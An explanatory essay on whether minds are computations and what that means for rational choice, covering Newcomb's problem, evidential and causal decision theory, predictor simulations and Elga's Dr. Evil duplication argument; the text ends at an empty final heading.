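# If a Mind Is a Computation: Choosing When You May Be Simulated, Predicted or Copied

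## What does it mean to say that a mind is a computation, and why would it matter for choice?

Computationalism is the thesis that having a mind consists in running a certain kind of computation, whatever material runs it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists mostly debate it as an account of how thought relates to the brain, but it also bears on the theory of rational choice. If the thesis is true, a second device that runs a person's computation also has that person's mind, and a good way to predict what the person will do would be to run the computation in advance. Someone who knows they face such a prediction has reason to consider that they may be the advance run. Whether that should change what they do depends partly on what a mind is and partly on what makes a choice rational, and people disagree about both.

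### What computationalists claim

The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. The symbol under its scanner and its current state determine what it does and which state it enters next. The model doesn't specify what the tape and scanner are made of, so they could be silicon chips, neurons, or pulleys and levers, to use the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*.

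A physical system that runs a computation is usually said to "implement" it. According to Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, though there are competing accounts. An instance is one physical run of a computation, so two computers running the same program produce two instances.

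Computationalists mean literally that a mind is a computation, though they need not think that anyone could reprogram a brain. Chalmers argues that there are computations such that any system that implements one of them thereby has a mind. He contrasts minds with digestion. A stomach implements some computation, since every physical system does, but a workstation that ran the same computation would not digest anything. Much of what makes the puzzles about copies and predictors compelling is this strong version of computationalism. If computers could only model a brain the way they model a storm, the simulated brain would not have a mind, just as a simulated storm does not produce rain.

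Functionalism is a broader view. It holds that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. That role consists of what tends to cause the state, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. Similarly, mousetraps of many designs are all mousetraps because they catch mice. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam joined the two views by proposing that the relevant roles are roles in a computation, and people have conflated the labels ever since. But they are different views, because the mind might have a functional organisation that is not computational, as Colombo and Piccinini point out in *The Computational Theory of Mind*. Whether computationalism implies functionalism is less clear. Colombo and Piccinini think it implies some form of functionalism on most accounts of computation, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that mental processes could be computations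 even if mental states were not functional states.

The difference between the two views has practical consequences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of functional description that each treats as decisive. The computational level is one of five, and the organisation of a living organism is another. Someone who thinks the organism level is decisive can be a functionalist and still deny that a program on a chip has anyone's mind.

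Computationalism also has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form holds that thinking, reasoning and deciding are computations. The stronger form says the same of consciousness, so a system running the right program would have some experience of reaching a decision. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reserves the name "computational functionalism" for the view that computational organisation determines consciousness. One can accept the weaker form alone, and Colombo and Piccinini allow for this: computation could explain how people reason and decide even if consciousness requires something more.

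### Reasons for it, and Searle's doubt

Colombo and Piccinini defend computationalism mainly by its usefulness. They argue that it lets physicalists explain how a belief and a desire can cause behavior that makes sense given what they are about, because a computer is a physical thing whose causal steps can fit what its symbols mean. No other known mechanism does this as well. Computational models have also proved useful in laboratory research. One model explains how honeybees choose flowers by supposing that the bee's brain computes the difference between the nectar it expected and the nectar it got. In other animals, certain dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a reward exceeds expectation and pause when it falls short, as if they carried the same error signal. The success of artificial intelligence is further evidence. All this supports the weaker claim far better than the stronger one,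 and even for the weaker claim, Colombo and Piccinini concede that successful models do not show that everything a nervous system does is computing. In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo (2026) calls computationalism both the main paradigm in cognitive science and one of its most contentious.

The usual argument that an artificial system could be conscious is a thought experiment. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with microchips that perform the same computations. Anyone who expects the person to still be conscious after the last replacement has some reason to think that an artificial system with the right structure could be conscious too. But the argument depends on that expectation, so it gives people who don't share it no reason to change their minds.

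The best-known doubt comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols, and he uses the rules, which refer only to the symbols' shapes, to work out which symbols to pass back. Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He is now running a program for Chinese but understands none of it, and a computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He argues that a machine that thinks would need causal powers equal to a brain's, and he sees no reason to think a program contributes to them.

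Many critics answer that the man is only one part of a larger system of rulebook, notes and symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle replies that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not know the Chinese word for hamburger. Defenders of a further reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* calls the virtual mind reply, accept that Searle would not understand even then. If someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers will not be Searle's. If anyone understands the questions, it is a second person whose memories and opinions come from the program, and Searle's ignorance is no evidence about that person. This seems to block the inference from "Searle does not understand" to "nothing does", but it gives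 no positive reason to believe in the second person, so someone who finds that person incredible need not change their mind.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, the decision problem at the centre of this subject, does not appear to be about minds. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had thought of it. A player faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The contents of the opaque box depend on a predictor, the agent in problems of this kind that forecasts a choice and arranges the payoffs accordingly. If the predictor expected the player to take only the opaque box, it put the million inside. If it expected the player to take both, it left the box empty. The player knows all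 of this, and also knows that the predictor is reliable and has already acted.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice give opposite answers. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, they differ because one considers evidential connections between act and outcome, while the other considers what the agent believes about causal connections between them.

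Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that has the highest expected value conditional on one's doing it. For an act A and the possible states of the world S,

EV(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

where P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act, V is the value of the resulting outcome, and the sum runs over all the states. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way the player goes. One-boxing is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. Under EDT the player should one-box, and the predictor need not be anything like so good for the answer to hold. Any accuracy above 50.05 percent will do.

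Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. It has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. In the one that the philosopher David Lewis gave in 1981,

EV(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the act can influence each outcome the agent cares about. The probability of K is no longer conditional on A, so even if an act is excellent evidence about which hypothesis is true, that does not count in its favor under CDT. In Newcomb's problem the player cannot now affect what is in the opaque box, so the two hypotheses are that the million is there whatever the player does and that it is missing whatever the player does. If the first has probability q, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth q × $1,001,000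 + (1 − q) × $1,000, which equals q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of q.

Philosophers remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39.0 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31.2 percent favoured taking one. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the game rewards irrational people, and that each one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* observes that defenders of CDT have to say that rational agents sometimes choose an undesirable act when a more desirable one is available, since learning that you are about to two-box is bad news about what is in the opaque box. Kment thinks that Newcomb cases do favour CDT, but that the philosopher Arif Ahmed has found other cases that favour EDT, so neither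 theory gets every case right.

EDT and CDT can also disagree without boxes or predictors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two isolated people each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. If the two are psychological twins, who think alike and know it, either one cooperating is strong evidence that the other will too, though neither can influence the other. EDT favours cooperating and CDT favours refusing, for the same reasons as before.

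### Judging the choice in advance

We can also ask which way of choosing would be best to have before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied anyone. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, a settled one-boxer can expect $990,000 and a settled two-boxer $11,000. One-boxing is therefore the advance-optimal policy, the way of choosing that has the highest expected value when judged before the problem begins (papers call it the *ex ante* optimal policy).

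Causal decision theorists can agree, because at that early stage the player's disposition can still affect the prediction. CDT therefore favours acquiring a disposition to one-box, if there is some way to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two camps might be reconciled by saying that it is rational to cultivate the disposition but irrational to perform the act it leads to. Philosophers have long disputed whether this succeeds or counts against CDT. Defenders say that acts and dispositions should be evaluated separately, and that a good disposition can lead to a bad act. Opponents doubt that a theory of rational choice is useful if its followers would have good reason to wish beforehand that they did not follow it.

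EDT and the advance-optimal policy agree here to the dollar, but EDT uses whatever evidence the player has at the moment of choice, while the policy is fixed before any evidence comes in. They can therefore recommend different choices when the player learns something before choosing, for instance by looking inside the opaque box.

### Knowing everything except where one is

The last piece of background is the idea of a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world as a whole is like. The philosopher John Perry described an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. Even if he learned every fact that a book can state, he would still lack the self-locating beliefs that he is Lingens and that he is in aisle five on floor six. The Stanford Encyclopedia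 of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) compares his trouble to having a complete map without the "you are here" arrow.

Missing the arrow can greatly affect what a person does. In another of Perry's cases, a bear attacks John while he is hiking with David. Both believe that the bear is attacking John and not David, and they agree about everything else in the scene. John curls into a ball, while David runs for help. They act differently because John believes "the bear is attacking me" and David does not, but this difference in belief is not a disagreement about the world.

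Lingens could in principle find a signpost. Lewis described a purer case, of two gods who know every truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and no further fact about the world would help, because they already know them all.

### Two ways in

Nozick's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its prediction. Suppose it builds a simulation of the player, presents the simulation with what seem to be two boxes, and fills the real opaque box according to what the simulation picks. If computationalism is true and the simulation is good enough, it is another instance of the player's mind, with the same memories and the same thoughts about what to do. The player can know everything that has happened, or is happening, and still, like one of Lewis's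 gods, not know whether they are the original player or the simulation. That uncertainty matters to the decision because a choice made inside the simulation causes the million to be there or not.

The idea that a mind is a computation can also matter for choice when nobody is unsure who they are. If deciding is a computation, a person's decision is the output of a procedure that may also be running in the predictor's computer or in a twin's head. Instances of one procedure give the same output when given the same input, so the person may seem to be choosing for all of them at once. Functional decision theory (FDT) turns this thought into a rule that one should choose whichever output would be best if every instance of one's decision procedure gave it.

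The first line of thought requires a stronger form of computationalism than the second. It requires the simulation to have a point of view, from which "which one am I?" is a real question, while the second requires only that deciding is a computation. Suppose Searle is right, and a simulated player understands nothing. Then a player who understands the rules of the game can conclude from that alone that they are the original, so the first line of thought doesn't apply. The second is unaffected, because Searle never denied that the room gives the same answers as a native speaker.

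## Does predicting a person create another instance of that person's mind?

A player in Newcomb's problem has reason to wonder whether they are a simulation only if the predictor may have run one. Radford Neal, a statistician and computer scientist, argues that a very accurate predictor would have had to simulate the player.

### The argument from prediction to simulation

The argument takes up about a page of Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, and has three steps:

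1. Some people find the choice between one box and two hard, and any part of their memories might affect what they do. To predict them with high accuracy, the predictor has to measure their brains and simulate their thinking in detail.
2. On a functionalist view of consciousness, a simulation that detailed is a conscious being.
3. The simulated player's thoughts are just like the real player's, so someone who is looking at the two boxes has no way of knowing that they are not the simulation.

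Neal concludes that the player should take only the opaque box, though this conclusion also depends on an expected-value calculation and on what a simulated player would care about. FQXi's popular article *Outside the Box* has the player always assume that they are the simulation, but the three steps support only being unsure whether they are.

Neal had written a paper on the idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. At least two other people thought of it independently in the meantime, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who published it on his blog in November 2005. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. He claims that a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. He then imagines a player whose mind wanders to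 a disliked counsellor at summer camp. The player counts the letters in the names of the camp, the counsellor and a confiscated snack, gets an odd number, and takes one box. To predict that choice, the predictor had to know which childhood memory would come up. Aaronson calls the choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could reliably predict it could predict anything else about the player. The player can't find out whether they are the simulation by pinching themselves, because the simulated player does the same.

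Neal's version assumes functionalism about consciousness, while Aaronson's makes it true by definition that a good enough predictor contains another you. But a definition can't show that this other "you" experiences anything, and if it doesn't, a player who has experiences can tell that they aren't the one inside the predictor.

### Predictors that do not simulate

People predict one another all the time without simulating anyone. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. A predictor could then beat chance by finding out where each player comes from. It could also use the player's past behaviour, or paint the transparent box the player's favourite colour, knowing that they will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill uses these examples against FDT, but they also count against the simulation argument,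 because a predictor that knows only that someone is Scottish has not made another instance of their mind.

Neal (2026) agrees that such predictors are possible, and shows in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* how one might work. Suppose that 80 percent of potential players belong to a group in which 5 percent would take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 percent would. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 percent of the larger one. It will then correctly predict the choices of 77 percent of the one-boxers and 77 percent of the two-boxers.

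A little experimental evidence also comes from a study that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992, in which 40 people faced a version of Newcomb's problem after a long series of other games. A simple rule based on their earlier answers would have predicted about 70 percent of their choices. Neal thinks this figure is probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky picked the rule after seeing those same choices.

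Even so, 70 percent is far above the 50.05 percent at which EDT starts to favour one-boxing. A player can therefore face a genuine Newcomb problem with no reason to suspect that anyone has simulated them. Neal accepts this and thinks such a player should take both boxes.

His argument is about predictors that are almost always right, say 99.99 percent of the time. Collecting more facts about each player helps only up to a point. Once the description is detailed enough, it fits no past player, so the predictor can't rely on how past players chose. To use details such as the strengths of individual synapses, the predictor would have to know how brains work and simulate this player's brain as it deliberates. It would also have to simulate the room, since the choice might depend on whether a pencil lead breaks during a calculation.

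The player may also think of a new argument while deciding. According to a note from Constructor Theory, a research programme in physics, nobody can know a new idea before someone has created it, but a perfect predictor involves no contradiction, because a simulation could have the idea before the player does.

None of this proves that there is no shortcut. Neal says that anyone who thinks there is one should hint at how it would work without relying on causes that act backwards in time. That seems fair for people who find the choice hard, but many people don't find it hard. A commenter on Aaronson's post pointed out that if the simulation argument became famous, a predictor could check whether a player knew and accepted it, and would then have the least need to simulate the people it had convinced.

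Aaronson answered a similar comment later, in the discussion below *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*. If everyone were known to one-box, he wrote, predictors might grow lazy and fill every box. Two-boxing would then earn more money, and the predictors would have to go back to examining people. This reply addresses a predictor that treats everyone alike, but not one that examines each player and simulates only the doubtful cases. Someone with a long-settled view who faces the second kind should think it unlikely that they were simulated, however good its record is, because its overall accuracy is only indirect evidence of how it handled them.

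A poor record is also weak evidence that a predictor isn't running a simulation. Neal notes that a predictor could run a very accurate simulation and still have a poor record if a careless assistant sometimes filled the wrong boxes.

### How much of the person does the predictor copy?

Suppose the predictor does build a model of the player. It might copy only the player's behaviour, for instance as a long list of situations and the player's response to each. It might copy the player's decision procedure, the steps that lead from their beliefs and aims to a choice, and leave out everything else that goes on in their head. Or it might copy the whole brain, neuron by neuron, and put it in a simulated room.

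Computationalists should give different answers for these cases. On Chalmers's account, a list is not an instance of the player's mind, even if its predictions are always correct, because looking up an entry has nothing like the causal structure of a person's deliberation. Computationalists would most confidently expect another conscious person if the predictor simulated the whole brain. The copied decision procedure is harder to judge. If deciding is a computation, the copy decides, but whether it experiences anything depends on whether it includes the computations that consciousness consists in, and nobody knows which those are.

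A reader of Aaronson's blog objected that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes the player takes, and that a small part of the brain might be enough for that. Aaronson replied that the player could choose to base the decision on any feeling or childhood memory, so anyone who can predict the decision can predict the rest. Another reader doubted that people, with their limited powers of computation, can base a decision on just anything. Aaronson then said, more carefully, that the predictor must be able to predict the choice and anything the choice might depend on, and so it creates another instance of the player "at least at the specific moment" of choosing.

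The narrower claim is more plausible, but a player facing an accurate predictor can't use it to tell whether they are the original. A simulation that includes only what bears on the choice would normally leave out an itch in the player's foot. But if the player treats the itch as evidence that they are the original, it does bear on the choice, and an accurate simulation must contain the itch or something that has the same effect on the player's reasoning.

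Physics may limit how good a copy can be. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of a quantum state. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones*, reporting on a talk by Aaronson, explains that this would prevent anyone from scanning a brain with complete fidelity. But a predictor may not need a perfect scan if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, which a scanner could measure without disturbing them much. Neal says that nobody currently knows whether it does. He guesses that a simulation could in principle be conscious and quite similar to the player, but that with some players it would still have a significant chance of choosing differently. If so, a predictor could create another mind and still get the prediction wrong.

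Aaronson later came to suspect that people cannot be copied, partly because this would resolve several puzzles, including Newcomb's. A commenter in the online discussion *Scott Aaronson on free will* objects that a human-like mind running on a computer would be puzzled by the same problems. Because that mind could be copied, it would need some other solution, which might also work for people. Neal observes that copying would be easy if the player were an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer. The predictor could run a duplicate in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine and get a perfect prediction. He doesn't assume that the right choice for such a player would also be right for a human.

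### Could the simulation be unconscious?

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposes stipulating that the simulation is not conscious. The player knows that they are conscious, so they know that they are not the simulation.

Whether anyone can stipulate this depends on what the predictor copied. If it copied only the decision procedure, even a computationalist can agree that the copy may have no experience. If it copied the whole brain, a computationalist will say the stipulation is impossible, like a calculator carrying out every step of an addition without adding. The objection therefore works against a whole-brain simulation only if the stronger form of computationalism is false. Neal, who assumes functionalism, makes the same point. He allows that someone who believes in "zombie" simulations, which behave like people but experience nothing,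 can know that they aren't one. He thinks that person should treat the prediction as if it came from group statistics.

One reply to Bentham's Bulldog seems not to need computationalism. Suppose the player reasons "I am conscious, so I am real" and takes both boxes. A simulation that found no consciousness in itself would conclude that it was the simulation and take only the opaque box. The predictor would then fill that box, wrongly expecting the player to do the same. So if consciousness affects the choice, a simulation without it will predict badly.

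But the reply works only if the simulation's lack of consciousness affects its reasoning. If an unconscious simulation goes through all the same steps as the player, including "I am conscious, so I am real", it takes both boxes, as the player does, and the prediction is correct. To be accurate, the simulation needs something that has the same effects on the choice as the player's consciousness. A functionalist will say that anything that plays that whole role *is* consciousness. That may be right, but Bentham's Bulldog rejects that premise, and the predictor's accuracy gives no independent support for it.

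Bentham's Bulldog can give a good argument that the player still knows they are the original, even though an unconscious simulation would falsely reach the same conclusion about itself by the same reasoning. The player's evidence is the experience itself, not just the words "I am conscious", and the simulation has no such evidence. If the simulation has no point of view, the argument misleads nobody, and anyone who really wonders which one they are is the original.

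But this assumes that the simulation is unconscious. A player can tell by introspection that they are conscious, but not whether the predictor's simulation is, and outside a thought experiment nobody can simply stipulate the answer. So a player who thinks that computationalism might be true, and that the predictor probably simulated their whole brain, should assign some probability to being the simulation. That probability depends partly on how likely they think computationalism is.

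### Identifying with a prediction

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, suggest that it may not matter whether the predictor simulated anyone. A player who is sure that the prediction will match their choice should perhaps "anthropically identify" with it, that is, count the prediction among the things they might be. One justification Cooper and colleagues mention is that whether to identify with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. On this view, the player should treat anything that will act exactly as they do like an exact copy of themselves.

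Their mathematical framework similarly does not distinguish exact copies, which observe everything the agent observes, from what they call decision-theoretic copies, which need only act as the agent does in all relevant situations. This suits their main purpose of modeling many kinds of predictor as if each ran simulations.

The suggestion is hard to believe as a claim about what the player might actually be. Computationalists already accept that something with all the functional properties of a person's mind would be a mind of the same kind, but matching a single choice between two options is a far weaker condition. In a story by the philosopher John Pollock, which Neal discusses, the predictor reads a gene that inclines people towards one box or two. If the gene matched people's choices perfectly, a player who went by behaviour alone would have to give some probability to being a gene,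 or a line in the predictor's notes. But the player sees two boxes and wonders what to do, and a gene or a line of notes does neither.

The suggestion is easier to defend if the probability is only a tool for choosing well, not a belief about who one is. But its defenders would then have to explain why people should base their choices on a probability they don't believe.

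## If an exact duplicate of you exists, how sure can you be that you are the original?

A player who thinks the predictor may have simulated their whole brain has to decide how likely they are to be the simulation. One answer is that the probability should be one half if they are sure the simulation exists and is conscious. The best-known argument for this answer comes from a story that doesn't involve a predictor.

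In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga (2004) imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is now reading the same message. If Dup takes the steps that would deactivate a real battlestation and surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

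The Force can't reach the moon, so if the man reading the message can be certain that he is Dr. Evil, the threat is to someone else and he can carry on with his plans. Dup would be just as certain, but would have the bad luck to be wrong. If the man can't be certain which of the two he is, he has to weigh his plans against the risk of torture.

To see how large that risk must be, suppose that he cares only about what happens to himself and that destroying the Earth is worth 100 to him if he really is Dr. Evil.

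| | He is Dr. Evil | He is Dup |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 100 | −900 |

If p is his probability of being Dup, refusing has an expected value of (1 − p) × 100 − p × 900, or 100 − 1,000p. Surrendering is worth 0, so he should surrender if p is above 0.1. If p is one half, refusing is worth −400. If torture were worth only −50 to him instead, the threshold would rise to two thirds, and he should refuse even if p is one half. CDT and EDT give the same answers because surrendering neither affects which man he is nor gives him evidence about it.

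Dr. Evil might object that he remembers growing up as Dr. Evil, and that people are normally right to trust their memories. Elga answers with a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary is locked in the boot of his car overnight, knowing that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier waking, but that gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr. Evil can trust his childhood memories as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but he can't use them to tell whether it happened to him, because Dup has the same memories.

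### The indifference principle

To turn "he should be unsure" into a number, Elga uses centered worlds. A centered world is a possible world, complete in every detail, with one individual and one time marked in it, like a map with its "you are here" arrow. Two centered worlds are similar if they meet two conditions:

1. They belong to the same possible world, so they differ at most in which individual or which time has the mark.
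2. The marked individuals, at the marked times, are in subjectively indistinguishable states. They have the same apparent memories, and their experiences feel just the same.

Elga's Indifference principle is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", or degree of belief. Under this principle, Dr. Evil should give probability 1/2 to being Dup.

Without the first condition, you would have to give equal credence to being a brain in a vat in a very different possible world and to being the person you think you are. Elga calls this absurd. Some possible worlds are far more plausible than others, and Indifference does not govern how to divide credence between them. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes the same point about the Sleeping Beauty problem, where it would be a mistake to give the three possible awakenings equal credence just because they feel alike.

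### Three cases about Al

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) notes that the laws of probability do not imply Indifference, so Elga needs further assumptions. He gets them from three cases about a man called Al, who knows the procedure in advance in each case.

In Duplication, researchers copy Al and his surroundings while he sleeps. Al and the duplicate wake the next morning in indistinguishable states. Elga wants to show that Al should then give probability 1/2 to being Al.

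Toss&Duplication adds a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads. The researchers toss it and then duplicate Al whatever the result. The coin has no bearing on who anyone is, but Al knows its chance, and that gives Elga a fixed number to reason from. When Al wakes there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), and the same two with tails (TA and TD). Elga makes three claims about what Al's credences should be:

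1. P(heads) = 0.1, because that is the known chance.
2. P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1, because learning that he is Al would be no evidence about the coin.
3. P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1.

By claims 2 and 3, HA has a tenth of the combined probability of HA and TA, and also a tenth of the combined probability of HA and TD. So TA and TD are equally probable. By claim 1 they total 0.9, so each has probability 0.45. HA is then 0.05, which leaves 0.05 for HD. Al's credence in being Al is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.5. Since the coin was irrelevant, his credence is also 0.5 in Duplication.

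Claim 3 is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with the last case, Coma. The researchers again toss the coin and duplicate Al, but they let only Al wake if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate wake if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, which is the information in claim 3. Elga argues that this person should still give heads a probability of 10 percent, as Al did the night before, because he has neither gained nor lost any information relevant to the toss since then.

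Suppose Al trusts his memories instead. He wakes, concludes that he is Al, and is relieved that the coin landed heads. But he could have predicted the night before that whoever woke would feel this relief, even though there was a 90 percent chance that the duplicate would be the one to wake. Elga thinks this shows that the memories are no evidence about the coin.

### Is the argument circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, attack the defence of claim 3. In their view, Al has both lost and gained relevant information in Coma. He no longer knows who he is, and he has learned that who he is matches the result of the toss. What this implies about the coin depends on how likely he already thinks it that he is Al. If *a* is his credence in being Al when he wakes in Toss&Duplication, Bayes' theorem gives

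P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

If *a* is 0.9, his credence in heads should rise from 10 percent to 50 percent. It stays at 10 percent only if *a* is one half, which is what Elga set out to prove.

Elga replied by email that claim 3 could stand as an undefended premise, provided it is appealing independently of Indifference. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the premise appealing. They dispute only Elga's derivation, and still think that equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either hypothesis, and that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture enough.

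The foreseeable relief does seem to give claim 3 some independent appeal. Suppose researchers ran Coma a thousand times and everyone who woke was 50 percent confident of heads. Only about a hundred of them would be originals, so as a group they would be badly overconfident. But if Al leans towards thinking he is the original, he could reply that he wants his own beliefs to be accurate and doesn't care about the duplicates'. Counting everyone who wakes equally is already close to assuming Indifference.

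### Ignorance and precise numbers

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, had objected to the same step for a different reason. He follows the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in distinguishing risk from uncertainty. A bet on a roulette wheel is risky because we have good reason to give each result a particular probability, while the price of copper in twenty years is uncertain because we have no good reason to give any particular probabilities. Weatherson argues that a person with no evidence either way is uncertain, and that ignorance can't give them a precise probability fit to guide action.

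On his view, Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup should be a range, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.8. He can treat the two hypotheses alike by giving both the same range. With the payoffs in the table he should still surrender, since the whole range is above the threshold of 0.1. If he minded torture less, so that the threshold was two thirds, the range would extend to both sides of it and wouldn't settle what he should do.

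Weatherson thinks that even the outcome of a coin toss with a known chance can become uncertain in this way. He imagines Mack, who rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she can be sure that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, so her credence about the die becomes as vague as her credence about the race. In Coma, Al's credence about the coin could become vague because he has linked the coin to the question of who he is.

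Bradley (2010), in *Confirmation in a Branching World*, finds this odd. Al knows as much about the coin after waking as he did before, and its known chance is a reason to keep his credence unchanged. But Jane also still knows that the die was fair, and Weatherson argues that this may not be enough reason to keep her credence unchanged once she has learned of the link.

Builes gives a better reply in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, which is that choosing one range over another, such as 0.317 to 0.753 over 0.292 to 0.819, would be arbitrary. The least arbitrary choice may be the whole range from 0 to 1, but on the usual understanding of such ranges, someone who adopted it would be no more confident that two and two make four than that they are the original. It would also leave Dr. Evil without guidance if the threshold fell anywhere between 0 and 1.

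### Infinitely many duplicates

Weatherson also argues that Indifference leads to incoherence. In one story, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and gives each a serial number that she can't see. Under Indifference, she must think every number equally likely. The probability of each number must then be zero, although she is certain that she has one of them. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the list is infinite.

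Builes is willing to give up countable additivity, and points out that a more cautious defender can restrict the principle to worlds with finitely many candidates. The restriction deals with Morgan, but apparently not with Odysseus, another of Weatherson's examples. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him, makes two duplicates, tells them the same story and rolls again. If that roll is a six, he tortures both duplicates. If not, he releases them and makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Whichever Odysseus he is, the chance that his own roll will be a six is one in six. But whenever the process stops, Dr. Evil tortures more than half of all the Odysseuses who ever existed (one of one, two of three, four of seven and so on). Each of these worlds has finitely many Odysseuses, so the restricted principle applies, and Odysseus seems to need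 a credence of both one sixth and more than one half that he will be tortured. To avoid the contradiction, he must either give up countable additivity or let his credence differ from the known chance of the die.

That is a real problem for a general principle, and Weatherson takes such cases as strong but not conclusive evidence against it. But they give Dr. Evil little reason to change his probability of being the original from one half, because he knows there is exactly one duplicate.

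### What counts as evidence, and what counts as one world

Elga assumes that people in indistinguishable states should have the same credences. But some philosophers hold that evidence depends partly on the world outside the mind. On Timothy Williamson's view, which Weatherson cites, a person's evidence depends on what they know. An ordinary person's evidence may then include the fact that they have hands, which rules out being a handless brain in a vat, even one with similar experiences. Likewise, Dr. Evil's evidence might include the fact that he is on the moon.

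Bradley answers that Elga needs only the premise that credences should depend on one's subjective state, and doesn't need the two men to have the same evidence. This is unlikely to satisfy Williamson, who would deny that premise. Builes instead drops the reference to subjective states and holds that you should be indifferent between any two positions in the same world that are both compatible with your evidence, whichever theory of evidence is correct. A follower of Williamson can accept this and still say that Dr. Evil may refuse to surrender, unless the message has destroyed his knowledge of where he is.

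Builes takes a world to be the whole of reality, so whether his principle covers a predictor's simulation, which usually runs before the player chooses, depends on one's view of time. Eternalists think that past, present and future things all exist, so they must be indifferent between being yesterday's simulation and being today's player. Presentists think that only present things exist, so for them the simulation and the player are never parts of the same reality, and the principle does not require indifference. Elga makes no such exception, since he also applies his argument to O'Leary's two awakenings, which happen at different times.

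### Is there a right answer at all?

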